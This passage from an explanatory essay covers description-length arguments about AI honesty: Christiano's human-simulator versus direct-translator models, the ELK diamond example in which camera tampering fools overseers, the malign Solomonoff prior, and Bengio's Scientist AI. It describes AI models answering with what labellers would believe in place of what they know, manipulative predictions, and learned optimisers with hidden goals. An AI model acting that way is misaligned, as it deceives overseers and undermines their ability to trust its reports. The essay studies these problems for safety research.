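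Programs have another advantage for studying causes, because a person can read them and change one part. Case and Danger also built a version that looks for differential equations in sparse, noisy measurements taken over time. It recovered known equations from physics, the life sciences and business. A person can alter a term in such an equation and calculate what should follow, but whether the prediction is right still depends on the equation being causal.

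### Larger networks

Nobody appears to have trained a large language model on its full description length. *Curvature-Weighted Capacity Allocation* (2026) uses MDL to decide how much capacity each layer of a language model should have, but states that the terms of its objective are not exact code lengths.

Abudy and colleagues suggest either developing faster hardware and software for gradient-free search or replacing the fraction code with smooth substitutes. The parity experiment already used a smooth objective, with a guarantee that the fraction code lacks, but training still found a solution millions of bits longer than the short one.

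## Would the shortest model of human data answer questions honestly?

The shortest model of human data might not answer questions honestly, because it may predict what people would say instead of reporting what its own predictions imply about the world. These answers differ whenever people are mistaken or deceived. Researchers have proposed several ways to make training favor honest answers, but each relies on unconfirmed assumptions.

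### Two models with the same training loss

In 2021 Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), compared two models that the same training could produce. Suppose developers train a network to use video of the past few days to answer questions about the near future, such as whether Alice will take the train home tonight. People write the answers in the training data. The intended model has a world model, which predicts events, and a translator, which puts those predictions into words. The instrumental model has a similar world model but uses it to predict what those people would answer.

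Suppose the world model predicts that someone will blackmail Alice tomorrow and that she will hide it. If we ask whether anyone will threaten her, the intended model answers yes. The instrumental model predicts that the labellers would see an ordinary day, so it answers no. Its world model includes the blackmail, but its answer depends only on what the labellers would believe. If the training questions cover only events that the labellers understood correctly, both models give the same answers and so have the same loss.

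Christiano illustrates the cost of each model with invented figures.

| Part | Intended model | Instrumental model |
|---|---|---|
| World model, including people | 1 trillion bits | 1 trillion bits |
| Translator from world model to language | 10,000 | none |
| Pointer to the labellers' answers | none | 1,000 |

The instrumental model is shorter because its world model already contains people who know what words mean. It only has to find their answers, while the translator has to connect each word to the world model. The 9,000-bit difference is about a hundred-millionth of the total, but under the universal prior it makes the instrumental model 2^9,000 times as probable as the translator.

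The translator might also reuse the world model's information about language. Evan Hubinger, who worked on the problem with Christiano, considers this plausible in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, but gives two cases in which it fails. If the world model represents people as networks of neurons, the meanings of words are hard to extract from it. If it represents their reasoning directly, a translator that copies that reasoning also copies their mistakes.

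Errors in the labels also favour the instrumental model. If 1% of 100,000 labels are wrong, a model that treats the errors as noise needs about 8,100 bits to mark them. A model that can predict the errors saves most of those bits. Having to list exceptions counted against the false rule that swans are white, but here it counts against the truth, because the exceptions are human mistakes. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* points out that with even one wrong label, "tell the truth" no longer fits all the data, while "say what the questioner believes" does. A comment under *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* adds that many wordings of an answer can be correct. Even an honest model therefore has to predict people to match the labeller's wording.

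### Making the translator pay for itself

Christiano proposed training one network with two outputs, or heads. One head translates the world model's knowledge into answers, and the other predicts what the labellers would say. The network is described in two stages. The first specifies both heads and half of the world model, leaving out how people answer questions. The second specifies the rest, choosing only from versions that make the two heads agree on the training questions. Because the code doesn't have to cover the other versions, the second stage takes fewer bits.

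Very few possible models of people would use words correctly. If their share is 2^−10,000, which corresponds to the translator's cost, the agreement test saves 10,000 bits. With N for the trillion bits of the world model, the total is

(N/2 + 11,000) + (N/2 − 10,000) = N + 1,000.

This equals the total for the instrumental model. A program chosen only for being short could exploit the same saving, but it would have to search for a suitable model of people every time it ran, whereas Christiano's method does that search during training.

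Christiano would break the tie by adding questions that a simple labelling process gets wrong and a more careful one gets right. The careful process might use more cameras and help from AI, for example. He assumes that a head predicting the careful process takes 2,000 bits. The agreement test still uses only questions that the simple process gets right.

| Head that gives the answers | Other head | Bits for both heads | Bits saved by agreement | Total beyond N |
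|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translates | Predicts simple process | 11,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Predicts careful process | Predicts careful process | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Predicts careful process | Translates | 12,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |

A head that predicts the simple process cannot give the answers, because it gets the added questions wrong. The honest combination is 1,000 bits shorter, but only under several assumptions, including that the careful process is harder to predict than the simple one and that the labels contain no errors the network can predict. Christiano did not expect the details to hold up.

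One reader of the proposal asked why the two heads would not become identical, since one shared head is shorter than two. Christiano had already conceded that a network could make the heads agree by copying, and concluded that the test could at most offset the bits needed to specify the translator. The same reader objected that gradient descent does not "spend bits" by ruling out part of a list of models. The proposal measures the bits used by how far the weights move from their starting values, which amounts to assuming a normal prior. Like the L2 penalty, this measure can differ greatly from description length.

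Another reader questioned whether there is a single real answer. For example, "No one entered the data centre" may be a reasonable answer if only authorised staff did. Christiano replied that he had no general definition of honesty, but that repeating what a deceived person would say is clearly not honest.

Hubinger's objections are more damaging. The agreement test lets a model choose its world model from a restricted set while adding almost no bits to its description, and a dishonest model can use the test to impose a different restriction. It could leave its whole world model to the second stage and require that the world model predict one part of each training input from another, which saves a great many bits. An honest model could add the same requirement, but that may already determine how people use language, leaving the agreement test few more bits to save. The translator would then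 take more bits to describe than it saves.

Hubinger tried applying the test to all possible inputs instead of the training data. Since people cannot understand every input, he required agreement only where a person should be able to answer. A model in which people understand nothing satisfies that condition trivially, so the second stage no longer has to describe competent speakers. Hubinger calls this the "rocks for brains" problem and considers it basically fatal to this version.

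### Penalties on complexity and computation

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives the general problem its name, often shortened to ELK. In its example, an AI guards a diamond. A predictor forecasts the video that each action would produce, and the AI chooses actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some actions would let a thief take the diamond and make the camera show it still in place. The predictor must represent the tampering to predict the video correctly, so the developers train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions using the predictor's internal calculations. The reporter may become a direct translator, which reports what the predictor represents, or a human simulator, which works out what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer.

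"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" starts from the opposite intuition, that the human simulator is longer than the direct translator. The simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning, while the translator only has to locate certain concepts in the predictor. In Christiano's earlier comparison, the model of people was already there to reuse. A complexity penalty therefore helps only if the simulator cannot reuse such a model without adding much length.

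Even then, the translator may become longer as the predictor becomes more detailed. If the predictor works with atoms or fields, the translator needs extra rules to get from them to diamonds and people. Suppose the simulator takes 50,000 bits, and the translator takes 10,000 plus 15,000 for each extra layer of detail. With three extra layers, the translator takes 55,000 bits, which is more than the simulator. The length of the code for simulating a person's reasoning does not grow in this way.

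A penalty on computation looks more promising. The simulator has to repeat a person's reasoning for every question, while the translator can reuse inferences that the predictor has already made. But reading a predictor with 10 trillion variables may take longer than simulating a person, at least if the training questions require only easy inferences. Very hard questions do not necessarily help, because both reporters could fail on them, as they might with an encrypted message. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether a suitable set of questions would make honest reporting faster.

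They also consider penalising reporters that depend on late stages of the predictor's calculation. To report a theft, a translator needs only the part of the calculation that contains the theft, while a simulator normally needs the finished video. The penalty fails if a thief first tampers with the camera so that it always shows the diamond in place, and decides later whether to steal it. The reporter can then predict that people will believe the diamond is safe before the calculation shows whether it is. If this shortcut ever saves time in training, the penalty favours a dishonest reporter.

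The Alignment Research Center later offered prizes for new ideas, and its *ELK prize results* include a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more. If the video looks the same whether or not the diamond is gone, the human simulator gives the same answer in both cases, while the translator's answer changes. However, a reporter could also earn this reward by varying its answers for irrelevant reasons.

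In 2021 Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that a solution exists even for the worst case, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. The problem is still open. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that their design does not fully resolve it.

### Reasoners inside short programs

Christiano has also argued that the universal prior is malign, meaning that its predictions could serve the interests of beings described by some of its programs. As Mark Xu explains in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, a very short program can specify a universe with simple laws. If that universe runs for long enough, it may produce intelligent beings with goals. The program must also specify where its output comes from, such as one cell of a grid sampled at regular intervals, and the beings might gain control of that place.

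They would have a reason to do so if they cared about what happens in other universes. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* calls their universe Adversaria and uses Predictoria for the universe where someone uses the universal prior. The beings in Adversaria could simulate many simple universes to find out what important decision-makers in those universes observe. They could then output those observations accurately until a false prediction would lead to a decision they wanted.

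Adversaria's program would need a large weight to matter. The honest program has to describe Predictoria's laws and locate the observer's data within it. Suppose the laws take 150 bits and the location takes 300, while Adversaria's laws and output channel take 200 and its inhabitants' choice of target takes another 200. The manipulative program is then 50 bits shorter than the honest one. It can use fewer bits for the location because Adversaria's inhabitants work out which observers are worth influencing.

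Solomonoff's convergence theorem limits the damage but doesn't rule it out. If the honest program has 2^−50 of the total weight and predicts every bit with certainty, the mixture can assign the correct next bit a probability below 1/2 at most 50 times, but the beings would choose the times when errors matter most.

Critics question the arithmetic because there are far more complicated universes to manipulate than simple ones to do the manipulating, so each target may receive only a small share of the weight. If predicting certain data is widely useful, there may also be a simple reason, which a program could use directly without simulating anyone. The estimates on both sides are very rough, and the choice of programming language can easily shift a difference of 50 bits.

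Another reply is that a decision-maker could refuse to act as the manipulators want, which would remove their reason to interfere. But the decision-maker needs a model of the situation to recognise the manipulation, and that model comes from the same prior. *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* argues that the worry does not depend on Solomonoff induction, so replacing the universal prior would not necessarily remove it. *Changing my mind* gives the argument some credence but still expresses many reservations.

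Limited computation is a stronger reply for practical systems. A manipulative program has to simulate a universe until intelligent life appears and then keep running while that life studies other universes. A comment under *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* mentions AIXI-tl, a version of an ideal agent that considers only programs below a fixed length and running time. A strict time limit would exclude the simulation. Levin's measure would hardly penalize it, since even 10^120 steps add only about 400 bits. An exact simulation of our own universe would also be far too slow, so a strict limit leaves only approximate versions of both the manipulative program and the program that models our universe.

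The argument therefore does not apply directly to today's networks. They perform far too little computation to simulate the history of a universe, and gradient descent does not sample programs according to their length. In the parity experiment, it failed to find a solution of only 870 bits. A related danger is that a network might still learn to pursue a goal of its own and predict accurately in training only because doing so serves that goal. Christiano and colleagues treat such learned optimisers as a separate problem from translation. The malign-prior argument provides little evidence about how often gradient descent produces them.

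### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio and co-authors proposed Scientist AI in 2025 as a predictor that answers questions about the world without pursuing goals. In a July 2026 technical paper, Bengio and colleagues describe how it would weigh theories, each of which is a causal model written in language, mathematics or code. As in Solomonoff's mixture, shorter theories start with exponentially more weight, and the data then shift weight towards the theories that predict them best. The predictor should approximate the weighted average of all the theories' answers, so it doesn't have to choose the shortest theory. If the data can't distinguish between two theories, both keep some weight. For instance, an object's mass in kilograms may determine its mass in pounds in one theory, and the reverse in another.

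The main change in *The Case for Scientist AI*, from Bengio's nonprofit LawZero, is that the training data distinguishes factual statements from communication acts. A verified average temperature for Zagreb is recorded as a fact. A forecast about global warming is recorded only as something a certain source said, and the predictor must estimate whether it is correct. The training procedure must include the forecast's truth or falsity among the possible explanations of why the source made it.

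In the blackmail example, "the labeller wrote that nobody threatened Alice" and "nobody threatened Alice" become different statements, and the first can be true while the second is false. This removes the incentive created by wrong labels, because a mistaken label is still an accurate record of what the labeller wrote. Developers can also ask about the world without asking what a person would say.

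But the notation doesn't guarantee that the predictor interprets "nobody threatened Alice" as intended. It might learn to interpret a factual statement as meaning that the people preparing the data would accept it as verified. That interpretation fits every fact in the training data and fails in the same cases as the instrumental model. For example, if someone tampers with the vault's camera, the predictor could still assign a high probability to "the diamond is in the vault".

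Bengio and colleagues expect compression to prevent this. They argue that a hidden alternative meaning would lengthen the description, because one fact can explain measurements, translations and claims by many people. Christiano's figures show that the opposite could happen if a pointer to people's judgements is shorter than a full translation. The 2026 paper states its view as an assumption to test, for instance by comparing answers to paired questions about what is true and what someone claimed. Bengio maintains in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that such a system may withhold knowledge but will not lie, though this guarantee depends on the assumption about meaning.

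The design also avoids rewarding the predictor for making its own predictions come true, as a footballer could by predicting that his team will lose and then playing badly. Training therefore never uses the consequences of releasing a prediction. A separate program, the scaffold, decides whether to release each answer. Suppose a user asks whether a recipe will produce a toxin, and the predictor puts the chance at 55%. If the predictor also estimates a 30% chance that releasing this number will cause serious harm, the scaffold withholds the answer.

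Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one whose released answers add more than an accepted amount of risk even with these checks:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

If randomly initialised predictors are grouped by loss, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is the greatest factor by which training may raise that share. If R were one in a million and C were 1,000, the limit would be one in 1,000. The proof is short because it assumes that a suitable C exists. Nobody can yet calculate either number for a real system.

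The argument that R is tiny relies on harm requiring many coordinated errors. In one example, a chatbot harms 100 users only if the predictor misses the danger 100 times for each user. If each error had a 1% probability and all were independent, the probability of all 10,000 errors would be 10^−20,000. Bengio and colleagues say that the theorem does not assume independence. This matters because a single rule, such as "call an action safe if the supervisors would believe it is", could cause all the errors together. If describing that rule takes 1,000 bits, its prior weight is about 10^−301, far more than 10^−20,000. If an honest rule with a similar loss takes 10,000 bits, its prior weight would be lower than the dishonest rule's.

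The paper gives a partial answer to the malign-prior argument. A predictor can give weight to a theory containing malicious agents without becoming malicious itself. Bengio and colleagues expect such a theory to appear in the predictor's explanations and raise its estimates of harm, which would make the scaffold more cautious. But the agents in Christiano's argument would also try to control those estimates. The safety case assumes that the ideal weighted average would be safe behind the scaffold's checks, so it does not prove that the prior is free of this problem.

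The paper contains no trained system. It sets requirements for converting text into the two kinds of statement but gives no finished algorithm, and its accuracy results assume ever more data and computation. According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio, critics doubt that the approach would be as solid in practice as in theory and fear that it will arrive too late to matter. Bengio replies that it need not cost more than current methods, that developers could build it step by step, and that the same predictor could be the basis for a capable agent.
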